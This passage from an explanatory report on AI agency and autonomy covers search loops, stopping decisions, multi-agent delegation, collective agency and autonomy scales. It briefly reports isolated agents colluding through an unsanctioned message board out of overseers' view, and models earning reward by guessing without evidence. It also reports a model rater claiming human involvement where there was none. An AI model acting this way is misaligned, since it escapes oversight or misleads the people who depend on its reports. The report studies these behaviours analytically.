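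The larger of the two models, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, averaged 43.1% over seven sets of questions, compared with 30.4% for an untrained version with a single retrieval. The average rose from 20.0% to 36.1% on the four sets whose questions combine several facts, and from 44.2% to 52.5% on the three general sets. One would expect a larger gain on questions that combine several facts if the loop helps.

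But some of the gain probably comes from training. A version trained on the same questions without search averaged 27.6%, against 18.1% for an untrained model that answered directly. Jin and colleagues did not train a version limited to one search, which would have isolated the effect of the loop. The loop also barely helped the smaller base model on some hard questions. On Musique, one of the sets whose questions combine several facts, it scored 4.9%, compared with 4.7% for single retrieval.

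Another weakness of rewarding only the answer is that a model may earn the reward by guessing from memory when the document collection lacks the evidence a question needs, as *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports. Training then strengthens whatever searches happened to come before the guess.

*AutoSearch* (2026) builds on this line of work by rewarding the model for using as few searches as it needs. After each search, the software has the model give a provisional answer. The best search depth is the smallest number of searches after which that answer is right:

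$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \text{the provisional answer after search } t \text{ is correct}\,\}$$

If the model can answer the leave question correctly after its second search, a third search is redundant and lowers the reward. The number of searches needed depends on the model as well as the question, because a stronger model may need less evidence. A lucky guess could make this number look too small, since a correct provisional answer does not show that the model had the evidence for it.

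### How well models choose when to stop

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested a Search-R1 model on 200 questions and compared the model's own decisions about when to stop searching with fixed numbers of searches. Always searching three times was competitive.

| Stopping rule | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No search | 18.5% |
| One search | 34.0% |
| Two searches | 43.0% |
| Three searches | 46.0% |
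| Four searches | 47.0% |
| The model decides | 46.5% |

Further searches clearly helped, but letting the model choose how many to make had almost no effect on accuracy. The model made 523 searches, or about 2.6 per question. Before 143 of them, it could already have given the right answer. On ten questions, it had the right answer at some point, kept searching and ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the best point on every question would have raised accuracy to 51.5%, so the decision to stop matters, though this model made it poorly. The question set was small and exploratory, and each question accounts for half a percentage point.

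Other models stop too early. According to *DoGBench* (2026), the SeekBench study found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Another study, CaRT, found that models may rely on superficial rules such as the number of turns taken. A model that relies on such rules behaves much like the three-search script, even though the harness lets it continue.

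Recent models can still stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites designed to steer them towards particular products. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026, failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best available. Stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are a fair sample, but a seller who controls the order of results can also influence when the model stops.

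A model can also search for too long. *KARL* (2026) describes a run in which the model GLM 4.5 Air kept checking until it had used all 200 permitted steps, and never answered. The paper's own model appeared to stop when further searches added little, without following a fixed rule. But it sometimes stopped early when a question required arithmetic, and in one case it kept looking for a page with the total of some sports statistics instead of adding up the figures it had already found.

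One remedy is to take the decision to finish away from the model. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a program that runs around a research agent and can refuse its attempts to finish. In one run, the program sent the agent back to try combinations it had missed, then accepted a cautious conclusion that kept the original method. Rewriting the agent's instructions had not prevented it from stopping after one shallow pass. The program made the search more thorough by reducing the model's control over it, so a better search does not always indicate more agency in the model.

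### The loop against a well-built pipeline

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin et al., 2026) compares a loop against a fixed pipeline that is more capable than the one in Case B. The pipeline first sorts questions by whether they need retrieval. A model then writes a short passage that might answer the question, and the pipeline uses that passage as the query. A separate program, called a re-ranker, puts the most relevant retrieved documents at the top. In the loop, the model has one retrieval tool and can choose whether to use it, reword the query, or retrieve again. The loop never took more than three turns.

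The tests used questions about finance and general knowledge, factual claims to verify, and a forum about English grammar. For several of them, Ferrazzi and colleagues scored the ranking of the first ten documents from 0 to 100, giving a relevant document less credit the further down it appeared. If only one document is relevant, the ranking scores 100 when that document is first and 50 when it is third.

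| Test | Fixed pipeline | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to retrieve, finance (F1) | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to retrieve, grammar forum (F1) | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to retrieve, factual claims (F1) | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Ranking after rewriting the query, average of four sets | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Ranking after refining the results, average of two sets | 49.5 | 43.9 |

F1 combines precision, the share of retrievals that were appropriate, with recall, the share of questions needing retrieval for which the model retrieved. The loop's poor result on factual claims came mainly from recall, which was only 49.3%. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the result to needless retrieval, but the low recall implies that the model failed to retrieve for about half of the claims that required it.

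The loop's advantage in rewriting queries came mostly from the general knowledge questions, where it scored 51.7 and the pipeline scored 43.9. This benefit comes from letting the model write the query, which Case C also allows. The last row is more relevant to Case D, because there the model could read the results and search again. On that row, the loop did worse than the pipeline with its re-ranker and slightly worse than a single plain retrieval, which scored 45.5.

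The pipeline's final answers were usually at least as good as the loop's. On the finance questions, with the largest Qwen model, another model judged 95.5% of the pipeline's answers acceptable, compared with 91.8% of the loop's. The gaps were similar for the two middle-sized models, and only the smallest model did better in the loop.

On finance questions, the loop also used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and 1.7 times as many output tokens, and it took about 1.5 times as long. On the grammar forum, the paper's cost table gives average ratios of 3.6 for input and 1.8 for output, while its text gives 3.9 and 2.0. The loop's inputs are longer because the harness resends the earlier steps each time.

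These results are good evidence that a loop is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence about questions like the one on leave. The four sets average between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents per question, and Ferrazzi and colleagues did not choose them for questions in which one fact determines the next search. They also gave the re-ranker to the pipeline but not the loop, and suggest that adding one to the loop could help considerably. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

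### How errors build up

A dependent step can also pass on a mistake. Suppose the company has two employees called Ana and the first search returns the wrong one. The second query then contains the wrong date, the archive returns a real policy for that date, and the model writes a fluent answer about the wrong employee's leave.

If a task needs $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

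$$P = p^{\,n}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$, the chance of success, $p^n$, is about 0.36. It falls below one half at the fourteenth step, or at the sixty-ninth if each step succeeds 99% of the time, so a small gain in reliability allows a much longer task.

Checking can offset much of the loss. Suppose a check catches a share $c$ of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and allows one new attempt with the same chance of success. The probability that a step ends up correct becomes

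$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

If the check catches 80% of errors, $p'$ is 0.988, and the chance of completing all twenty steps rises to about 0.79. For the leave question, the check might compare the surname and department in the record with those in the officer's request. The loop lets the model search again if it detects a mismatch. In Case C, the model could detect the mismatch but could only report it.

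The calculation assumes the new attempt is independent of the old one. A model that repeats its query with one word changed will probably get the same wrong record. ReAct's repeated thoughts and the near-copies in Ning and colleagues' logs suggest this is common. Vijay and colleagues therefore trained Orion to back out of unproductive searches as well as to refine promising ones.

The simple formula can also be too pessimistic. Vijay and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models that answered complex questions correctly still failed on 50 to 60% of the smaller questions that made them up. A model can fail a step and still give the right answer, perhaps because it already remembers that answer. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the model carried out each step correctly.

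### How long a task models can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, gives a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described the figures it published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

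The growth in time horizons from minutes to hours shows that models have become much better at completing tasks with many dependent steps. But the hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner. A model with a 16-hour horizon also has a 50% chance of failing a task of that length, which is too high for work such as changing staff entitlements unless someone checks it.

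The horizon also doesn't measure independence. A task that takes a person 16 hours counts as a 16-hour task whether the model works alone or someone approves each of its commands. The folder watcher in Case F may run unattended for a year, even though a clerk could make each of its comparisons in a few minutes.

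## When a model hands work to other models

In Case D, one model runs every search. In Case E, a lead model can pass searches to subagents, each of which runs its own tool loop and sends back a report. The lead has little to hand out for Ana's leave question, because the policy search has to wait for her hire date. Suppose the personnel officer instead asks, "How much parental leave does each of our six national offices offer, and when did each last change it?" The search about the Oslo office doesn't depend on what a model learns about the Lisbon office, so six subagents can work at once.

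### From the question to the combined answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that works this way. The lead model first writes a plan. The software saves a copy because it truncates the model's input beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. The lead then writes an instruction for each subagent. Anthropic found that an instruction needs an objective, a format for the report, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. For the Lisbon office, the instruction might request the current number of weeks and the date of the last change, name the policy archive as the source, and exclude other kinds of leave.

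Each subagent starts with a separate input and returns a condensed report. In the June 2025 system, the lead waited for a whole set of subagents to finish. While they worked, it could not redirect them and they could not coordinate with each other. The lead then decided whether to send out more subagents, for example if the Oslo report gave no date. Once it had enough information, another model matched the claims to their sources.

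Early versions of Anthropic's system delegated badly, and some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In response, Anthropic added rules of thumb to the instructions, such as one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The people who wrote those rules therefore partly determine how many subagents the system starts.

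With a lead model, the subtasks depend on the question. A programmer could instead write code that always sends the same six subtasks to six models, which Anthropic calls sectioning. This would handle the officer's question well, but it would research all six offices even if she asked only about Oslo, and it would miss a seventh office until someone edited the code.

In some designs, the model and the code each control part of the delegation. In a code sample from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a model splits the question into parts, code starts one subagent for each part, and the model combines the findings. The model chooses the subtasks, but the code requires delegation and allows only one round of it.

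### Where extra models help

A Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

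The comparison between single-agent and multi-agent systems did not hold token use equal. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent run uses nearly four times as many as a single-agent run. It concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

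Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled comparison. They gave single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and total number of iterations, so each member of a group had fewer iterations than a single agent. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from using several models. In the "separate models" column, software joined the models' outputs without comparing them.

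| Task | Single agent | Separate models | Lead model with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, having a lead model delegate to subagents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One subagent could study a company's filings while another read news about regulation and a third assessed the effect on operations. The crafting game needed a short sequence of steps that depended on one another. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. In a group, one model researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every model could already see, and a third did the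 crafting, which was the only necessary work.

The average change across all six tasks and four ways of organising a group was −0.3%, but this average is of very little use for predicting the result on any particular task. Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Office tasks were a partial exception, because models that exchanged messages as equals, without a lead, gained 5.6% there. The same arrangement gained 9.2% on web research.

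The web research gain for a lead model, 0.2%, is far below Anthropic's 90.2%. The tests differed, and Anthropic's system did best on questions that split into independent searches, but the difference in token use probably matters too. Even the controlled study equalised iterations, not tokens. Kim and colleagues report that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, which makes the groups' losses more striking and their gains harder to credit to coordination. The software repair and command-line results also rest on only 20 tasks per configuration, and all the models are old by late 2026.

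A theoretical argument favours the single agent. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single model could have in its input, and $M$ the messages that other models write on the basis of $C$. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result from information theory:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material behind them. A subagent's report on the Lisbon policy may leave out an important clause, but it cannot add a true fact that the subagent had no basis for. Tran and Kiela gave single models and groups of models the same reasoning budget. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0% on questions that require combining several facts, compared with 37.6% for models working in sequence and 34.2% for models given parallel subtasks. The groups did better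 with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela note that a budget this small produces essentially no useful reasoning.

The inequality applies to the best possible use of $C$, but real models can use a long input poorly. For the six offices, $C$ would include every page that any subagent read, which might not fit into one model's input. In such cases, a short report can be more useful than the full material, as Tran and Kiela accept. Their single models answered in one pass, without a tool loop, so the experiment tests divided reasoning more directly than divided search.

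Many published gains may have the same explanation as Anthropic's. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies, many of them about models that debate an answer. A group of models beat one attempt by a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and software picked one answer, typically the most common. In data from one of the studies, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, five models debating reached 71.5%, and a simple vote over five answers reached 74.7%.

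### Another tool, or someone to direct

Whether delegation adds to the lead model's agency depends on what the lead decides. The quality of the results would not show how much agency it has.

To the lead model, a subagent looks like any other tool. One of Anthropic's code samples gives a coordinating model three tools whose names begin with "delegate_to", one for each specialist. In the notation used for the loop, Case E only enlarges the set of available actions:

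$$\mathcal{A}_E = \mathcal{A}_D \cup \mathcal{G}$$

where $\mathcal{A}_D$ contains the searches and answers available in Case D, and $\mathcal{G}$ contains every instruction the lead could write to a subagent.

But while a search phrase only has to match the right document, an instruction has to state a goal clearly enough for another model to choose the steps. The lead therefore has to decide what to specify and what to leave open. It also has to judge a subagent's report without having read most of the pages behind it. If the Oslo subagent reports 20 weeks, the lead must decide whether to accept the figure, ask for the source or send a second subagent to check.

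Both abilities have simpler counterparts in Case D. A model that writes "I need policies issued after March 2023" has set itself a subgoal, and it also has to decide whether to trust a retrieved page. Directing others also doesn't require much agency. A dispatch program may assign deliveries by a fixed rule, even though the drivers choose their own routes. The lead model's agency depends on whether it sets suitable goals and revises them when circumstances change.

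The test Huang and colleagues propose for search, changing only the latest result, would also work for delegation. A tester could remove the date from the Oslo report, or make two reports contradict each other, and see whether the lead model follows up. A lead that merges whatever comes back contributes little more than the software in Kim and colleagues' "separate models" arrangement. One that asks for the missing date exercises the same kind of control as a good searcher in Case D, over a wider range of actions. Delegation is therefore a further step in degree, smaller than the step from a single search to a loop.

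Delegation can have a larger effect on autonomy. If six subagents each make ten searches, sixty searches take place between the officer's question and the answer she reads. She would be no more involved if code always started the same six subagents.

### Who arranged the coordination

Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what agents do. Models can do a lot of both without choosing to. In another of Anthropic's samples, one model writes a program and a second tests it. If the test fails, code adds the reported problems to the first model's instructions and runs that model again, up to three times. Each model's work depends on the other's, but a programmer decided that they would work together, in what order, and when to stop.

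When a developer provides delegation as a tool, the lead model can choose whether to use it, for what, and how often. This choice supports a claim about the lead's agency in a way that a coded exchange does not. The developer still made delegation possible and knows where it happens, so they can easily limit it, or remove the tool and turn Case E back into Case D.

Models may also coordinate even when nobody has set them up to. In August, METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

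Coordination of this kind is harder to attribute to a programmer, since nobody wrote the steps of finding and using a channel into the harness. It is therefore better evidence of agency than the same exchange in a system built for it. It is not conclusive, because simple parts can coordinate without any of them grasping the overall result, as ants do when they follow each other's trails. For oversight, it means that developers can no longer tell from a list of permitted tools which models can influence each other.

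### The group or its members

People often say that a company wants something, and philosophers disagree about whether to take this literally. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out the dispute. Peter French held that a corporation is an agent separately from its members. Christian List, building on work with Philip Pettit, holds that an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. He thinks suitably organised firms, courts and states really meet these conditions. Opponents reply that groups have only "as if" intentions, attributed to them by analogy with people or because a legal system treats them as having intentions.

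The research system arguably satisfies List's conditions, with the collected reports as its picture of the world and the officer's question as its goal. But each subagent may satisfy them too, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot. The conditions are too easy to meet to settle whether the group or its members should count as agents.

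Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a more discriminating test: a group is a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They tried this on a simulation of five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted each result as if every country were one agent with its own goal. They then compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original result.

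| Way of deciding | Error, countries as agents | Error, no change predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, a mechanism from economics | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The citizens were similar in all three cases, so how well the description worked depended on how the group combined their preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues also warn that one can describe anything as an agent by assigning it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, but that such a description predicts nothing. They do not claim that their test captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

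Suppose the Oslo subagent fails because the archive is down. Code with six fixed subtasks combines the other five reports and stops, so describing the group as seeking all six figures predicts the wrong behaviour. A capable lead model tries again or sends another subagent, as that description predicts, but the lead's own goal already predicts the second attempt, so describing the group adds little. In an orchestrator arrangement, it is usually clearer to call the lead an agent, along with each subagent while it runs its own loop, than to count the group as another agent.

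There is more reason to describe a group of models collectively when it has no lead. If its members divide a task among themselves and replace those that fail, an observer may predict the outcome better from a shared goal than from any one member's instructions. Jørgensen and colleagues raise the possibility that such a group could have capabilities and goals that differ from those of any member. Checking each model separately would then miss them.

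## Who starts the work and who sets the goal

Acting without a human trigger is a poor test of whether an AI system is an agent, though people often use it. Two examples show why.

Suppose the personnel officer writes, "Find out how parental leave law has changed in our six countries since 2020." A research assistant then spends an hour writing search phrases, opening some pages and skipping others. It finds that two sources disagree about Portugal, looks up the statute, and decides when to stop. The model makes several hundred choices in response to one human sentence. By contrast, the script that copies files every night starts without a human but makes no choices.

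### Four questions about triggering

The label "human-triggered" combines four questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The last column describes a version of Case F in which a change in the policy folder starts a tool loop.

| Question | Research run | Nightly script | Folder watcher with a tool loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts the run? | The officer | A clock | A change in the folder |
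| Who chooses the steps? | Mostly the model | The programmer, in advance | Mostly the model |
| Who can intervene? | The officer, while it runs | An administrator, who is probably asleep | Anyone with access who knows it is running |
| Who sets the goal? | The officer, in her request | Whoever wanted backups | Whoever wrote the standing goal |

How a run starts matters little to agency. Suppose a programmer adds a timer to the assistant in Case C that sends it the question about Ana's leave every morning at nine. No person starts the run any more, but the model reads the same input and makes the same decision about searching. If starting unprompted counted toward agency, the timer would make the model more of an agent without changing anything the model does.

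The exception is a model that schedules its own work, for example by using a calendar tool to start another search on Friday. The model then chooses when to run as one of its steps. Who starts the work also matters for oversight, because nobody is waiting for the answer to an unprompted run, so a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

Whether a person can intervene doesn't depend on who started the run either. The officer may have no way to stop the assistant she started, while a folder watcher that nobody started may need a clerk's approval before it sends its list.

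### Goals given and goals generated

People supplied the goals in all three columns of the table. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, made the source of a system's goals the difference between an agent and an autonomous agent, two terms that other researchers were using interchangeably. In simplified notation, their scheme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{object} &= (C, F)\\
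\text{agent} &= (C, F, G), \quad G \neq \varnothing\\
\text{autonomous agent} &= (C, F, G, M), \quad M \neq \varnothing
\end{aligned}$$

Here *C* is the set of actions the thing can perform, *F* the set of its perceivable features, *G* the set of its goals and *M* the set of its motivations. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment, and it may belong to someone else. A motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals. For example, greed might lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

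Luck and d'Inverno count an object as an agent whenever it serves someone's goal. In their example, a coffee cup is an object while it sits unused and becomes an agent when someone fills it, because it then serves that person's goal of storing coffee. A waiter has to judge whether a half-full cup is still serving a customer before clearing it away. By this very low standard, the search tool and the database are also agents whenever they help answer the officer's question, and it makes no difference whether the model chose to search.

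The scheme is more useful for tracing where goals come from. If every agent took its goal from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno end it with agents that generate goals from their own motivations. For the leave question, the search tool serves the model's subgoal of finding a hire date, and the model serves the officer's goal of answering a query about Ana. The officer has her own reasons for wanting the answer, so the chain ends with her.

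In Case F, a person wrote the folder watcher's standing goal, though that person may have since left the company. The folder watcher is therefore an agent under this scheme, but not an autonomous one, even if it chooses its own searches.

Another of Luck and d'Inverno's examples casts doubt on that verdict. They describe a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation, which they define in terms of fitting tyres to cars, maintaining power and avoiding breakdowns. When its power runs low, the robot may replace the goal of fitting tyres with that of recharging. They present this as a way for a robot to be autonomous, even though a designer presumably installed all three motivations.

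Suppose the folder watcher is instructed to keep the personnel office informed and to keep its search costs within a monthly budget. A new policy arrives on the 30th, when the budget is nearly gone, and the watcher adopts the goal of postponing its search until the 1st. If maintaining power is a motivation, staying within a budget seems to be one too. Luck and d'Inverno say that motivations, unlike goals, are not describable states of the environment, but a sufficiently charged battery seems to be such a state. Either a fairly simple program can generate its own goals, or a motivation has to be more than a standing rule that produces goals.

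*Autonomy*, a later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, separates two meanings of autonomy that this example combines. One is independence from others, which comes in degrees, and the other is the ability to generate one's own goals, which the chapter treats as all or nothing. It cites Barber and Martin, who measure independence by an agent's share in decisions. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that shares decisions has less, and one with no part in them only follows commands.

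An agent can depend on others and still generate its own goals. A researcher who needs a librarian to open the archive still has her own reasons for going there. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy, partly because people can measure and adjust it. The approximation is poor for Case F, because a very independent watcher may still pursue only the goal someone gave it.

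### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean independence from the user, and treat it as something a developer designs into an agent. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" to mean only an impetus for action, so that the definition can cover software.

Feng and colleagues call agency and autonomy "distinct levers for agent governance." A developer can reduce agency by taking away tools, or reduce autonomy by requiring approval. Their calculator-only agent has little agency but a great deal of autonomy, because it processes large numbers of calculations in the background without supervision.

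They divide autonomy into five levels according to the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they take one request through all five with the same model, tools and computer. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release.

| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work, reads reports and analyses data | Suggests search phrases and summarises on request |
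| Collaborator | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the agent's | Drafts the plan, reads reports and mentions obstacles such as a paywall |
| Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, but cannot take over | Plans and carries out the work, asking for advice on what to explore |
| Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important actions | Chooses sources, data and methods, and asks only when blocked |
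| Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off | Does everything, including the finished report |

A human starts the work and sets the goal at every level. The label "human-triggered" therefore fits both an assistant that suggests search phrases while someone works and one that writes an entire report without accepting any input.

However, the levels do not isolate the power to intervene, because the agent also chooses more of the steps as the user's role shrinks. An operator plans the work herself, so a model that could have planned it does not. If agency is defined as a capacity, the model's agency stays the same, but the model uses less of it. Someone watching the model's behaviour would still see the power to intervene and the choice of steps change together.

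Case F also fits awkwardly, because Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request, and no one makes a request when a file changes. The person who set up the watcher comes closest to being a user, but they are an observer only if they read its log, and otherwise have no role.

A higher level of autonomy need not bring much more risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money without help with one that needs its user's approval to do so. The two pose similar risks if the user can approve with a simple click. Feng and colleagues also worry that people who approve many actions stop reading them.

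Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by giving it a set of tasks with no help, then adding help in stages until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This would detect an agent that stalls without permission, but it would also give a low level to one that isn't very good at the tasks. The result would depend partly on capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

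### What tools add to a model's profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose efficacy scale gives no credit for observation, also have a scale for autonomy, which they define as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They treat autonomy as one of four components of agency, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the scale from one that engineers use for self-driving cars. A "principal" is the person or group a system acts for.

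| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Act only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | Carry out one automated task, with everything else under direct oversight |
| 2 | Carry out a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over |
| 3 | Perform most tasks independently, but rely on the principal for critical decisions |
| 4 | Perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
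| 5 | Perform all tasks without oversight or control |

The nightly script and the calculator agent would probably both score 1, because each automates a single task, although Feng and colleagues describe the calculator agent's autonomy as high. The ratings differ because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's lower levels depend on how many tasks a system can take on, as well as on how closely someone supervises it, so a script doesn't move up their scale by running unattended for ten years.

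They combine the four scores into what they call agentic profiles:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is another system that people trigger but do not direct. Humans start and end its games, but it chooses its moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5.

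Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions, but the two systems differ in their underlying models as well as their tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the gain in goal complexity to Claude's stronger reasoning, and the gain in efficacy to tools that let Claude operate other software directly.

The extra point for autonomy is harder to assign. They award it because Claude can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. This requires tools, a harness that allows repeated calls, and a model that can stay on task.

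A fair comparison would rate the same model with and without tools. By Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools would probably keep its 4 for goal complexity but fall to 2 for efficacy, and perhaps to 2 for autonomy. Tools would then explain one or two of the three points. They say that a single model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and environment, but their published profiles do not include a model rated both ways.

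Those tools also included control of a web browser, which is much more than one optional, read-only search. Such a search would not raise the efficacy score, and a single call is not a long sequence of actions. The scales are too coarse to capture the decision to retrieve, so Cases B and C would probably have identical profiles.

They also count self-set goals under goal complexity, where a system that generates its own goals without limit reaches level 5. For Luck and d'Inverno, generating goals is what makes an agent autonomous. Two people who agree on every fact about a system could therefore disagree about its autonomy because they define the term differently.

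### How much people leave to deployed agents

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of how people supervise agents, mostly from Claude Code, its programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, dependent on the model, the user and the product. The same model can therefore have more autonomy in one deployment than in another.

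The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, counted from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic doubts that better models explain the rise, because turn length rose smoothly, even when new models came out. These figures are actual running times, whereas METR's time horizons measure how long a person would need for a task.

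People supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The product's default settings may explain part of the change, since they require approval until the user changes them.

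Experienced users give less permission in advance but more correction along the way, so whether they grant more autonomy depends on what counts as involvement. The research assistant's user could do either, and she would start the run with the same sentence in both cases.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic notes that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency, even though it limits the system's autonomy. If the officer's assistant finds two employees called Ana and asks her which one she means, it has chosen a sensible step and handed part of the work back to her.

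Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls made by programs that other companies build on its models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Kind of task | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring checks on whether a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders with gathered information | 7.6 | 1.7 |
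| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The recurring checks, which resemble Case F, have the highest autonomy score and the lowest risk score in the table. Retrieving medical records at a person's request scores four times as high for risk. Risk here seems to depend more on what a system can read or move than on whether someone has just asked it to act.

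The scores are rough. Anthropic could not tell whether some actions were simulations, and it recommends using the scores only for comparison. Its description of high autonomy also combines independent decisions with little human involvement, so a health check that involves almost no decisions can score 8. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but this figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

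Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

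Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Novices' prompts typically led to about five actions and experts' to about twelve, so people who know exactly what they want may leave more of the steps to the model.

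A person started each of these sessions. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it says is a substantial share of activity, so the figures are weak evidence about runs like those in Case F. Programming is also easier to supervise than most work, because people can test the result.

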